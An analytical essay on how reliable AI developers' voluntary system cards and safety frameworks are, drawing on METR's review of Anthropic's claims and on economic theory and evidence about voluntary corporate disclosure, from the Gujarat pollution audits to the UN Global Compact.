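# Voluntary transparency reports by AI developers: how reliable they are and whether they are declining

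## What these reports are and what they claim

AI developers publish documents about the safety of their systems. Some appear on the day a company releases a model and describe what the model can do, which tests the company ran and what safeguards it added. Others state in advance what the company will do if a future model turns out to be dangerous. Company staff write these documents and decide what goes into them, so they are self-assessments, in which a company judges its own conduct or product. There has been little outside verification, in which someone the company does not control checks its claims. Details about AI and its risks have come mainly from the companies, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* noted in November 2026, and the Trump administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves.

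### The documents and their readers

The oldest form is the model card, a short document in which a developer describes a model's uses, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and her colleagues proposed it in 2019, when a typical model did one narrow job such as spotting smiles in photographs. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on how developers report test results and found that the model card template suits today's general-purpose models poorly. The template has a section for ethical considerations but none dedicated to safety tests and risk assessments.

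Large developers now put that material in a system card, a longer report released with a model that covers their own safety tests, risk judgments and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with tighter and looser safeguards respectively, is more than 200 pages long. About thirty pages cover catastrophic risks and forty cover the model's capabilities. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, ran most of the tests itself. The terms "model card" and "system card" are easy to confuse, and Anthropic has used both for its own reports. In the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, one entry changes "model card" to "system card", but another, four days later, refers to "the Opus 4.5 model card".

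A safety framework is a company's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Each contains capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards apply. A model's system card reports whether the model reaches those thresholds, though the answer is not always clear. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but it applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out.

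"Transparency report" is the loosest of the terms. Here it means any public account a developer gives of its models or conduct, including model cards, system cards and periodic publications not tied to a single release. Examples of the periodic kind are Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models as a group, and its Threat Intelligence Reports, which describe misuse the company has disrupted.

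A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law enforces. It can appear in a safety framework, a joint pledge with other companies or a single sentence of a system card, and small changes in wording matter. Anthropic corrected a commitment in the Opus 4.6 system card from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models", to match the original promise. With the added word, the promise covers fewer models.

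Who reads all this? Allison-Hope and Wallace, two specialists in corporate reporting, list investors, governments, civil society groups and AI researchers in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (2026). Each group has different decisions to make. A benchmark result may help a researcher or a customer and mean little to an investor, who would rather know who on the board answers for risk. The two authors conclude that one report cannot serve everyone. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that drafted disclosure recommendations which the article promotes, and Allison-Hope counts it among his clients.)

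### From pledges to legal duties

The practice grew up in a few years, first as custom, then as promise and lately as law:

- March 2023: OpenAI publishes a system card for GPT-4.
- July 2023: seven companies promise the White House, among other things, to report publicly on the capabilities and limits of their major new models.
- September and December 2023: Anthropic and then OpenAI publish their first safety frameworks.
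- May 2024: sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks of their own.
- August 2025: the EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- January 2026: California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, takes effect.
- August 2026: the European Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models begin.

By 2026, system cards are often only partly voluntary. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card describes a separate compliance framework that the company wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, and the company tests models under that framework and its own policy together. Readers cannot always tell which paragraphs the company would have written without a legal duty.

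### Four questions about a report

Whether such reporting is in decline depends on which of four things one measures.

Coverage is whether a report exists. It declines when a company releases models without a report or publishes the report long after the release. Anyone can count the reports, but measuring coverage also requires deciding which models should have one. System cards come with releases, but companies also train and use models they have not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three such models at Anthropic, whose training ended between July and October 2026. A company could therefore publish a card for every model it releases while the number of its models without a public card grows.

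A report's content is how much it discloses, and length is a poor guide to it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, compared Anthropic's 150 pages on that model with Google's brief overview of tests for Gemini 3 Pro, and found that both companies mentioned tests without giving the results. Content can decline even as a report gets longer, if the company drops results or practises selective disclosure, keeping the favourable facts and leaving out the unfavourable ones.

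Accuracy is whether the published statements are true. A decline in accuracy is the hardest to see, since a false statement looks like a true one until somebody checks. Corrections are an ambiguous measure, because a rise in them could mean that a company is making more mistakes or that it has become more willing to admit them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes one such correction in its changelog. The company had written that the model's training on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, used only the public training set, when it had used a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets.

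Follow-through is whether a company does what it promised, and it declines when the company breaks a promise. A company can also weaken the promise itself, which keeps its compliance record clean even though it now promises the public less. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on updated thresholds for two of the gravest dangers in its framework, novel chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research. An update may not loosen a threshold, so readers need to compare the old text with the new to judge follow-through.

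These four can change independently. A law that requires publication will raise coverage but may not improve accuracy, and a company that makes only vague promises can easily keep them.

### What it takes to check a claim

Outsiders can test some claims in a system card much more fully than others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model on 22 September 2026, contains claims at three such levels.

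Benchmark scores are the easiest claims to check. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Anthropic states in the card that Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds its earlier Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5* reported a launch score of 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the tasks are public, anyone with paid access to the model can rerun them and compare the results.

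To rerun a test, outsiders need the developer's prompts and scoring method as well as the model, because scores can shift a good deal with the wording of the prompt. When Dhar and colleagues filled in their template for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they could name the metric behind only five of eleven capability scores. Comparisons between companies are even weaker. Anthropic notes in the Fable 5.1 card that its figures for rival models generally come from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards. Even a successful rerun doesn't show how the model achieved its score. Outsiders could not have discovered the ARC-AGI-1 error by running the puzzles again, because the error concerned the training data.

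The claim about weapons is harder to check. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities but not "CB-2". According to the Fable 5.1 card, a CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and a CB-2 model could stand in for the experts whose scarcity, in the company's view, limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 because its results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept that model under the threshold.

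To test this, an outsider would need a version of the model without the usual safeguards, because the public version blocks many questions about biology. Anthropic used trials with people as well as automated tests, which included designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered viral shells will still package properly. The outsider would also need biologists to judge whether success at such tasks is good evidence that a model could help make a weapon. Anthropic held its own judgment on this for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

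Any patient reader can examine one part of the claim, the definition of the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi writes that Anthropic had earlier narrowed the novel-weapons threshold from significantly helping threat actors in general to replacing scarce experts. He considers the new threshold strictly harder to reach, and he objects that Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the system card. He has a point about the wording, since a change that removes cases from a definition is more than a clarification. Whether expertise is the main obstacle to a novel weapon is a question for specialists, and the value of a "not CB-2" finding depends on the answer.

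The claim about the speed of AI development is the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic states that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its pace of development, meaning they do not show that its own AI systems have durably doubled the rate at which it improves its models. The evidence consists of the company's training records, its scores for unreleased models and the experience of its staff, none of which is visible through the product.

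Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with its determination. The testing was done by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and takes no payment for the work. For the hands-on part of its evaluation, METR had ten business days of access and five test tasks (METR, 2026). It stated that it did not intend to verify compliance with any particular threshold, and Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's summary. Anthropic's wording is therefore accurate, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that METR confirmed the determination.

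Checking this kind of claim properly takes far more evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on evidence including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR went further between August and October, studying training data, computing resources, results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR said its figure was higher because it included models not yet released.

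METR's estimate does not quite refute the September card. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the part due to AI comes to about 1.7 times, short of a doubling, with wide uncertainty in both directions. The estimate also describes October, some weeks after the card. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, in a comment that appears in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's policy and thought that the threshold had apparently been crossed already. Even people with unusually good access can disagree about what counts as "sustained" or "attributable". Inside information can also be unreliable. Staff using the newest internal model put their own productivity at around twelve times normal, and METR gave those answers very little weight.

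### Why companies publish and why they withhold

Companies give several reasons for publishing. Allison-Hope and Wallace write that Anthropic's threat reports help governments, security teams and rival developers to recognise similar attacks. They add that the reports ground policy debates in real cases and are part of the company's accountability to the public. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company opened its data to METR because outsiders and policymakers struggle to see how fast frontier research is moving when most of it happens inside a few companies.

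The reports also have a commercial use. Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), advertises the model's record score on an internal test of behaviour and refers readers to the system card for details. Using the same test results for disclosure and marketing gives the company a reason to prefer some results to others, though it does not make the results false.

Companies withhold information to protect security, trade secrets and confidential dealings with governments. The Seoul commitments allowed for all three. Companies could hold back information if releasing it would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and they were to share fuller details with trusted parties such as their home governments. The public therefore cannot tell whether officials have seen the information missing from a report or whether nobody outside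 the company has.

Outside evaluators work under the same limits. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and because it had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about the model. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's study of its pace of development, and by METR's account it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR had set out to study. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The argument about other developers has some force, but it applies most strongly to the evidence that would settle whether Anthropic's claim is true.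 METR conceded that readers must trust its judgment more than would be ideal.

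## What economic theory and experiments predict about voluntary disclosure

When a company redacts a passage or omits a test result, readers have to decide what the gap means. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, usually with a seller and a buyer in mind. Sanford Grossman argued in a 1981 paper on warranties and product quality that a seller gains nothing by hiding bad news, because buyers will assume the worst. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman whose buyers expect any information he withholds to be unfavourable to his product. In these models, any firm with something better than the worst to report discloses it, so almost every firm ends up disclosing, a process economists call unravelling.

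If AI developers and their readers behaved like this, voluntary reporting would need little help from the law.

### A market of ten firms

Suppose ten firms each sell one product, with qualities of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Each firm knows its own product's quality, but buyers know only the range. A firm can prove its product's quality or say nothing, and it wants buyers to value the product as highly as possible.

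At first nobody discloses, and buyers value every firm at the average, 55. Firms with a quality of 60 or more are undervalued, so they disclose. Buyers now know that a silent firm's quality is between 10 and 50 and value it at 30, so the firms with 40 and 50 disclose. The firm with 30 discloses in the next round, and the firm with 20 in the round after that. Only the worst firm stays silent, and it gains nothing from this because buyers can work out that its quality is 10.

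Now let disclosure cost 15. A firm discloses only if its quality minus 15 is more than buyers would pay for a silent firm.

| Round | Value of a silent firm if disclosure is free | Firms that then disclose | Value of a silent firm if disclosure costs 15 | Firms that then disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 60 to 100 | 55 | 80, 90, 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 40, 50 | 40 | 60, 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
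| 4 | 15 | 20 | 25 | none |
| 5 | 10 | none | | |

With the cost, the process stops while the four lowest firms are still silent. The firm with 40 would be left with 25 if it disclosed, the same amount buyers already pay a silent firm, so it stays silent.

The result also depends on what buyers initially expect. If they already expected the firm with 40 to disclose, they would value a silent firm at 20, so the firm would pay 15 to disclose and keep 25. A custom of reporting can therefore sustain itself, but once a few firms have broken it, it may not come back, even if costs and quality have not changed.

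An AI developer probably loses much less from the effort of writing a report than from what rivals or attackers could learn from it. That loss may be largest for the most advanced developer, which has the most to give away. In the example, every firm loses the same 15 by disclosing, so the firms that stay silent are always the weaker ones. If the loss rose steeply with quality, some strong firms would stay silent too, and readers could infer less from silence.

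### When the conditions fail

Full unravelling depends on four conditions: outsiders can verify what a firm discloses, disclosure is free, buyers know that the firm has the information, and they distrust a firm that withholds it.

The argument fails without verification. Every firm claims 100, so buyers learn nothing from the claim and go back to valuing all ten firms at 55. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that are free to make and impossible to check. In the standard analysis, from 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still convey some information if the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing. The speaker can credibly indicate a broad range ("fairly high", say) but not an exact figure, and the range gets wider as their interests diverge. In the ten-firm market, every seller wants the highest possible valuation, so their claims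 convey no information.

The claims in a system card fall between proof and cheap talk. A score on a public benchmark is closer to proof, while a sceptical reader had reason to treat Anthropic's statement about the pace of its research as cheap talk until METR examined some of the company's records. AI also differs from the textbook market because it is not always clear which claims flatter the company. For example, a developer that reports a dangerous capability admits a risk but also advertises a powerful model.

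Unravelling also fails if buyers are unsure whether a firm has anything to disclose, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose there are twenty firms, two at each level of quality, and only one firm in each pair has tested its product. The untested firms can't prove their quality, so they stay silent, and a tested firm with a bad result can hide among them. In the end, tested firms with a quality of 50 or more disclose and those with 40 or less do not. Buyers value every silent firm at about 46, including the one that knows its quality is 10, even though disclosure is free and buyers make no mistakes.

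*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes listeners who are unsure both of the facts and of how much the speaker knows. One of its examples is Alberto Gonzales, the former US attorney general, whose motives as a witness were still unclear about ten years later.

Readers of system cards face the same difficulty. If a card doesn't mention a particular danger, the developer may never have tested for it, or may have tested and disliked the result. A card that mentions a test but omits the result is more suspicious, and thezvi found such omissions in both Anthropic's and Google's documents. Dye's explanation for silence no longer applies in that case, because the reader knows that a result exists.

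Every round of the process depends on buyers distrusting silent firms. If buyers kept valuing silent firms at 55, the process would stop after the first round. The five best firms would disclose, the five worst would stay silent, and buyers would overvalue the silent firms by 25 on average.

### When critics frighten firms into silence

In these models, buyers punish a firm only by valuing it less. Real companies also face campaigners, who often target hypocrisy rather than bad performance. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists denounced BP, which had publicised its efforts on global warming, while Exxon, an outspoken climate change sceptic, attracted less attention. Lyon and Maxwell (2011) based a model on this pattern in *Greenwash*.

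Greenwash here means selective disclosure that makes a company's environmental or social record look better than it is, even if everything the company says is true. The cruise line Royal Caribbean presented its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of environmental progress, but it had installed the equipment on only 3 of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed under Alaska's strict laws. Electric utilities in a voluntary US programme reported cuts in greenhouse gases between 1995 and 2003 while their actual emissions rose, because the programme's rules let them report only their successful projects.

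The firm in the model has two activities, each of which succeeds with probability *r*. The market knows *r*, so it is in effect the firm's reputation. By the time the firm reports, its manager has learned the outcome of each activity with probability θ. He can't lie, but he can leave things out. If he reports a success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates. If he is hiding a failure, the activist proves it with probability α and inflicts a penalty *P*. Lyon and Maxwell divide the expected penalty by the most the firm could gain from greenwashing, which is the difference in value between a success, *u*, and a failure, *d*. The ratio is η = α*P*/(*u* − *d*).

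A manager who knows only of failures reports nothing, however large the penalty, but the penalty does affect the choice of a manager who knows of one success and one failure. He can report both, only the success, or nothing, and reporting nothing is safe because the firm has claimed no credit.

If there is no penalty, the firm always reports only the success. With a small penalty (η below ½), its choice depends on its reputation. A firm that the market expects to fail reports both outcomes, because the success improves the market's view of it and the failure was already expected. A firm with a middling reputation greenwashes by reporting only the success. A firm with a high reputation reports nothing, because the market already assumes that it succeeds and reporting the success would only attract the activist. At reputations between these levels, there are ranges in which firms mix two of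 these strategies. Once the penalty cancels the whole gain (η of 1 or more), greenwashing disappears. The firm then reports both outcomes if *r* is below 1/(2 − θ) and nothing if it is above.

A numerical example shows why the manager's knowledge matters. A success counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and a firm with *r* = 0.7 faces the full penalty. If the firm reports its one success and one failure, its value is 1. When θ is 0.2, the market assumes the manager probably has no news and values a silent firm at about 1.3, so he says nothing. When θ is 0.8, the market expects him to know and values a silent firm at only about 0.6, so he reports both. Pressure therefore silences firms that have good reputations but know little about their own effects.

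Lyon and Maxwell infer that governments may have reason to encourage environmental management systems, the internal procedures a firm uses to measure its environmental impact. A safety framework could play a similar role for an AI developer. If the company has committed to running a particular test, readers know it should have the result and are more suspicious if it doesn't publish it.

The model also fits AI developers in that critics can search a 200-page system card for omissions, but if a company publishes nothing, they can only complain about that. In the model, the manager cannot lie and all the facts eventually come out. But with AI, false statements may go unnoticed and some risks may never be measured.

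*The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Work in Progress, 2016) describes a study that counted a company as disclosing selectively if it published many minor environmental indicators but not the consequential ones. Scrutiny from civil society and the spread of global norms of transparency influenced how likely companies were to do this. However, a fall in selective disclosure does not prove that readers are better informed, because in Lyon and Maxwell's model a firm can also avoid the charge by saying less. Forecasts here also call for caution. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Lyon studies how major companies disclose information to the public*, Lyon himself had expected greenwashing to decline and was surprised when it surged in the early 2020s. In 2023 he co-wrote "No End in Sight?", a review of the subject.

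### Voluntary schemes as clubs

When companies make a pledge together, each one's reputation depends on the others. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash treat voluntary environmental schemes as clubs. A member bears the cost of meeting the club's standards and in return shares its reputation, a benefit the club can deny to non-members. That reputation is valuable only if monitoring and sanctions keep out free riders, companies that claim membership without meeting the standards.

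In the ten-firm example, suppose no firm can prove its quality on its own, but the five best form a club and each spend 15 to meet its standards. Buyers value members at 80 and outsiders at 30, so each member nets 65. If the club never checks its members, the other five can join without spending the 15. Buyers then value all ten firms at 55, which leaves the founders with 40 and the free riders with 55. The founders then do better if they stop spending too, and membership no longer indicates quality.

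Schemes differ in how they guard against this. Outside auditors check companies that seek certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. But Ralph Nader complained in 2000 that companies could "bluewash" themselves just by signing the UN Global Compact, a voluntary code of corporate conduct.

According to the theory, it matters who checks the signatories of a joint AI pledge such as the Seoul commitments, and whether a company that fails can lose its place. The comparison with factories is weaker in one way, because buyers may need a badge to tell which of thousands of little-known factories are clean, while there are so few leading AI developers that a government or a large customer can learn each one's record.

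### An experiment on silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a two-player laboratory game to test whether people distrust silence. The sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the true number. Revealing the number was free, and receivers knew that the sender had seen it, so the rules guaranteed every condition for unravelling except distrust of silence.

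A receiver with no other information would guess 3. But senders with a 4 or a 5 would then reveal their numbers, and the best guess for a silent sender would fall to 2. Senders with a 3 would then reveal theirs, lowering the best guess to 1.5, and senders with a 2 would follow. If everyone reasons this way, receivers treat silence as a 1.

In the experiment, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender kept silent. Receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. When asked for their beliefs, senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. They appear to have kept quiet because they correctly judged that silence would work.

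The game was about as favourable to unravelling as a test can be, so its failure there makes it less likely in harder settings. Players could also easily notice when a sender stayed silent, whereas readers of a long system card may need to know the field well to notice that a result is missing. They also seldom learn later what the company left out, so they get little feedback. On the other hand, investors, officials and full-time critics have more experience than laboratory subjects and more reason to be careful. The experiment can't show how much a missing report lowers their opinion of a company, or whether their scepticism spreads to the wider public.

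A column on VoxEU, a site for economic policy research, concluded that policymakers should help customers interpret what it means when a company doesn't disclose something. Scorecards that record what each developer leaves out, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, are one way to do this.

### Who chooses and pays the checker

Outside checks can make claims verifiable, but only if the checkers report what they find. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this in a two-year randomised trial with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

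Since 1996 Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, with readings from three visits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules barred auditors from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and those who filed false reports could lose certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. The researchers inferred that auditors often did not take all the readings.

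The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with these changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
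- In the second year an auditor's fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit and 73% as just below it, at between 75% and 100% of the permitted level. When the engineering colleges measured the same thing, only 19% of their readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit.

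The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But auditors under the new system still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements, so some false reporting remained.

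Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely moved. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator mostly reserving severe penalties for extreme violations, so accurate information changed conduct where a serious penalty was likely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit, and in over 70% of cases when they were more than ten times the limit.

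The reform made audit reports more accurate but did not increase the share of plants that submitted them. In each of the two years, 70% of plants under the new system submitted audits, compared with 74% of the other plants in the first year and 64% in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. They found some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, because the pollution auditors reported jumped when the payments began, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the findings may not apply to other sectors and that, over a longer period, the people who repeat the readings might start to collude with the auditors.

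Gujarat had numerical emissions limits, instruments that could measure the same chimney twice, and a regulator with the power to shut a plant down. No comparable instrument exists for measuring whether an AI model could replace scarce weapons experts, so we can't use the 80% figure to predict how much a similar reform would improve system cards. The lesson about incentives is more likely to carry over. Auditors with the same training misreported when their client could hire someone more lenient the next year, and were more honest when it couldn't. METR works unpaid, which removes one source of pressure, but the developer still decides whether to invite it and on what terms.

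### Predictions that observed reporting can test

If publishing is becoming more costly, the ten-firm example implies that developers in the lower middle will stop first, because they gained least from reporting, and that the best will continue. If a leading developer stops instead, it more likely has valuable secrets or fears its critics. A missing report should also have consequences for a developer, such as lost customers, lost investment or awkward questions from officials. If one company omits a report without consequence, others have reason to do the same.

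Developers that disclose selectively should score well on many minor indicators and poorly on the few that matter most. A company's total score could then rise without readers learning any more about the dangers of its models. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts that, after public criticism of partial reports, developers with poor reputations will disclose more and well-regarded ones will disclose less, so an increase among both groups would be evidence against the model.

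Cheap-talk theory and the Gujarat results both suggest that outsiders will tend to find worse results than companies report, and that self-reported figures will bunch on the safe side of a threshold. Bunching is hard to detect without many comparable readings, and AI developers have few thresholds, most of them stated in words rather than numbers. It is more practical to compare a company's result with an outsider's on the same model. If the two usually agree, the case for distrusting self-assessment is weaker.

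Club theory predicts that if nobody monitors a joint pledge, the companies that signed it will behave much like those that didn't. Signatories should do better only in schemes that can detect and punish a breach.

A developer may leave a result out of a report because it is bad, because publishing it would help attackers or rivals, or because nobody ran the test. One way to tell these reasons apart is to ask the developer to show the result in confidence to someone independent. A developer worried about attackers or rivals can often agree, one with an embarrassing result has a reason to refuse, and one that never ran the test has nothing to show.

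## How older voluntary reporting schemes fared

AI pledges are too recent to be a good test of club theory's predictions about unmonitored schemes, but some schemes in other industries have run for decades. The largest, the UN Global Compact (2026), reported more than 25,000 participants in November.

UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan announced the Compact at the World Economic Forum in 1999, and the UN launched it in July 2000. Members promise to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. To join, a company needs only a letter from its chief executive. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, trace this undemanding design to the founders' ideas about how companies change. John Ruggie, who did most to shape the Compact, described its core as a learning forum where companies would share good practices, which would gradually drive out bad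 ones. Georg Kell, its executive director, said in 2010 that the Compact "does not make judgments" and that it deliberately kept its entry barrier low so that companies with serious problems could join and learn from others.

### The yearly report

A member's one lasting obligation is a yearly report, the Communication on Progress. For most of the Compact's history, the report had to include a statement of continued support, a description of practical steps in at least two of the four areas, and some measurement of outcomes. A 2009 change required companies to cover all four areas by their fifth year.

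Companies now report through an online platform, where the chief executive signs a standard statement and the company then fills in a questionnaire or uploads its own sustainability report. The common questions make companies easier to compare but still leave them a good deal of discretion. According to the UN Global Compact's *Communication on Progress 2026 Step-by-Step Submission Guide* (2026), extra questions on water, biodiversity, air pollution and the reuse of materials appear only if the company considers those topics material to its business. When a question asks for a number, the company has to enter one only if it first marks the answer as "Known", so a missing number is as ambiguous as silence in Ronald Dye's model. Companies that joined in the second half of 2025 could also file in a "private mode" that keeps the answers off their public profile.

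The UN Global Compact does not check whether the answers are true. Its *Integrity Measures Policy* states that it has neither the mandate nor the resources to monitor or measure what participants do. Its web page about the report, *The Communication on Progress*, disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of the data that companies submit. A member can therefore keep its place by sending an inaccurate report on time, although it can lose its place for not sending one.

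The Compact leaves it to activists and the public to expose false claims, but it has a procedure for complaints of "systematic or egregious" abuse. Its office forwards the complaint to the company, asks for written comments and may offer to mediate. As a last resort, it can delist the company for the abuse if the company has admitted the conduct or a court or similar body has found it guilty. The Compact asks everyone involved to say nothing in public until the matter is resolved, and Berliner and Prakash note that its website shows neither the complaints nor their results. Even in this procedure, the penalty for not responding is more predictable than the penalty for abuse. If a company refuses to discuss a complaint for two months, the Compact may label it "non-communicating", the same label it gives companies that miss a report.

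### From a missed report to delisting

The Compact had no way to remove members that failed to report until it introduced its integrity measures in 2004. Under those rules, a company that missed one yearly deadline was labelled "non-communicating" on the website. After a second consecutive missed deadline it became "inactive", and after another year of inactivity the Compact delisted it, publicly removing it from the list of participants. Berliner and Prakash calculate that a new member could go four years without filing a report before it was delisted. Changes in 2009 cut this to two years.

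The current rules remove companies much faster. Companies had until 31 July 2026 to file that year's report. Those that missed the date became "non-communicating" on 1 August, and they will lose their membership on 1 January 2027 unless they file by the end of December. A delisted company can apply to rejoin if it includes an up-to-date report.

The number of delisted companies grew as the Compact began to apply its rules. In October 2006 it delisted 335 "inactive" companies, according to the UN Global Compact's *Global Compact Delists 335 Companies* (2006). It dates its formal delisting policy from January 2008, when it removed 394 companies. By June of that year the total had reached 630, with 4,619 businesses still taking part, according to the UN Global Compact's *630 Companies Delisted as Part of Integrity Measures* (2008). The total was 1,005 by 6 October 2009, as Ecotextile News' *1,000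 companies delisted by UN Global Compact since 2008* reported.

The Compact's expulsions rose relative to the number of reports due. In the first half of 2013, 3,288 participants had a report due and 2,233 companies filed one. The Compact expelled 99 companies in those months, equal to 3% of the number due (UN Global Compact, 2013). In the first half of 2014 it expelled 285, or 8% (Duurzaam Ondernemen, *UN Global Compact expels 285 companies in first half of 2014*). The share was 10% in the second half, and expulsions for the whole year totalled 657 (Sustainable Brands, *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*).

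*The delisting dilemma* (Larsen, 2015) found from the UN Global Compact's own records that more than 13,000 businesses had joined at some point by the end of 2014 and 8,300 were still active, so more than a third had left. *UN Global Compact Expels More Participants than New Participants Join* (Rasche, 2015) reported that the Compact admitted 1,072 participants and expelled 984 between January and October 2015. Andreas Rasche, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, warned that membership might soon stagnate, but it grew in the long run, to more than 23,000 companies by 2025, according to Sustainability Online's *2025 showed change is possible through shared ambition*.

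Turnover has stayed high alongside that growth. In September 2024 the UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* page listed 16,107 participants removed for missing reports. By mid-2026 the Compact gave a total of 20,671, but that figure includes participants delisted for any reason, so the increase doesn't show how many more were removed for missing reports. Both counts include some universities, charities and other non-business members.

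On 20 August 2026, three weeks after the latest deadline, the UN Global Compact's *Non-Communicating Participants* page listed 4,941 names. Two weeks later it listed 4,703, presumably because late reports were still arriving. That is somewhat under a fifth of all participants, a high share for a duty that a company can meet by answering a questionnaire. Outsiders can see this only because the Compact publishes the names, so a scheme without such a list could have the same rate of non-reporting unnoticed.

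### Which companies fall silent

*Which Firms Leave Multi‐stakeholder Initiatives?* (2020) covers all 15,853 businesses that were active in or delisted from the UN Global Compact from 2000 to 2015. It finds that small and medium-sized firms were more likely to leave than larger or publicly traded ones, and late joiners more likely than early ones. Companies were less likely to leave if their country had a local Compact network. Delisting was also less common in countries with well-functioning public institutions, even after accounting for company size and sector.

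Rasche suggests that small firms either lack the staff to write a report or see too little benefit in membership to assign anyone to the job. Few customers of a small local firm care about its connection with the UN. This fits the ten-firm example with costly disclosure. But lack of resources can't explain every case, since the Italian magazine Vita named subsidiaries of Allianz, Barclays and GlaxoSmithKline among the companies expelled in one round.

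A missing report is also only weak evidence of bad conduct. When the Compact removed the first 335 companies, it acknowledged that a company might be following the principles without reporting on them. Rasche proposed asking for the first report before admission instead of a year or more after it. Companies unable or unwilling to report would then never join, so the membership total would be lower but more meaningful.

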